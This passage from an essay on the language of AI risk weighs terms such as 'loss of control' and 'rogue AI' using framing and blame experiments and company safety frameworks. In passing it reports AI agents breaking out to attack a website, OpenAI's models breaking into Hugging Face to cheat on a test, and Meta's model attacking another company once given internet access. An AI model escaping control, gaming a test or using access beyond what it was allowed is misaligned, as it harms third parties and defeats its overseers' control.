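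Some of the exaggeration comes from people who repeat the warnings. Gardels (2026), in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety*, wrote that Amodei had acknowledged that people "are losing control" over the latest models, but Amodei had written that AI's growing ability to build its successors "could outrun" people's ability to control it. Gardels also wrote that 1,200 agents had "conspired" to break out and hack a website, but METR found that about 700 had joined the attack. He offers no data for the claim in his title, though the response to the warning articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment is consistent with it.

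A related complaint is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites an experiment by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi, who found that stories about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about it without making them less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the complaint as it applies to individuals, but governments and research funders have limited time and money, so their attention could still shift away from current harms.

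### The case for sober names

Some defend terms like "loss of control" because officials will listen to people who use them. Amodei's advice to avoid language that sounds like religion or science fiction rests on this idea, and Cohn's experience supports it. When she asked the strategists well-informed questions in ordinary English, they treated her as "ignorant, simpleminded, or both". Once she used phrases such as "escalation dominance", they gave her long, detailed answers.

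Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, found that partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than speakers who used neutral ones. They saw speakers who used the other side's terms as untrustworthy and closed-minded. If "rogue AI" and "doomer" come to identify two opposing sides, an official on either side may stop listening on hearing the other side's term. A neutral term would excite allies less but give opponents less reason to reject the message.

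Standard names also make companies easier to compare. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), outside graders checked which categories of risk each company covered. They noted that the South Korean company NAVER addressed loss of control, biological risks and chemical risks but omitted nuclear risks and manipulation. Such gaps would be harder to find if every company invented its own vivid name for each danger.

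Cohn was heard when she used the strategists' language, but the better she became at it, the harder she found it to express her own concerns in it. Its nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to numbers and types of weapons, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist. Similarly, a lawmaker who learns only "loss of control" may learn to discuss thresholds and reporting deadlines without ever asking whether a company should build the system.

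A company can give a risk a sober name and still define it bluntly. NAVER uses "loss of control" as its heading and then defines the risk as "severe disempowerment of the human species". An official can find the category quickly and still learn how bad the company thinks it could be. This seems a better compromise than a mild term whose meaning someone has to look up elsewhere. There is less reason to protect voters from plain wording, given how the focus groups reacted to the story of OpenAI's model. Nobody seems to have run an experiment to test whether legislators and civil servants differ from voters in this respect.

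### Two actors in one sentence

The charges of euphemism and exaggeration may be compatible, because attention to the AI need not come at the company's expense. When Epstein and colleagues had people rate the responsibility of several parties, those who saw the AI as more humanlike gave more responsibility to both the AI and the technologist. Some experiments build in a trade-off. In the Super Bowl study, people had to divide 100 percent of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance, so more for one meant less for another.

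*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a proposal by the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio to treat an AI system as including both the machine and the people around it. They cautioned that debates about risk can confuse a machine's autonomy with the human autonomy that drives the harm. Under their proposal, a speaker can still say that an AI system did something, as long as the speaker also accounts for the people involved.

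The fairest wording for an event that has already happened usually states what both the company and the models did. An example is "OpenAI tested its models without some of their usual safeguards, and the models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test." This sentence addresses the complaints that "security incident" leaves out the models' actions and that "rogue" leaves out the company's. It also explains why the models broke in without suggesting that they felt anything, and at 22 words it is short enough for a news report.

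The same approach works when more parties are involved. In Meta's case, one could write that a contractor mistakenly gave Meta's model internet access and the model then attacked another company. Someone making a forecast could say, "If companies build AI agents that they can't control, those agents could do great damage while pursuing aims nobody gave them." The speaker uses a conditional because they don't know what will happen, but still states the danger clearly.

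It would be wrong to say that an AI is seizing power when people come to depend on one that does exactly as they ask, because the people are the ones acting. A company still investigating an incident can state which system was involved, who was running it, and that it doesn't yet know the cause.
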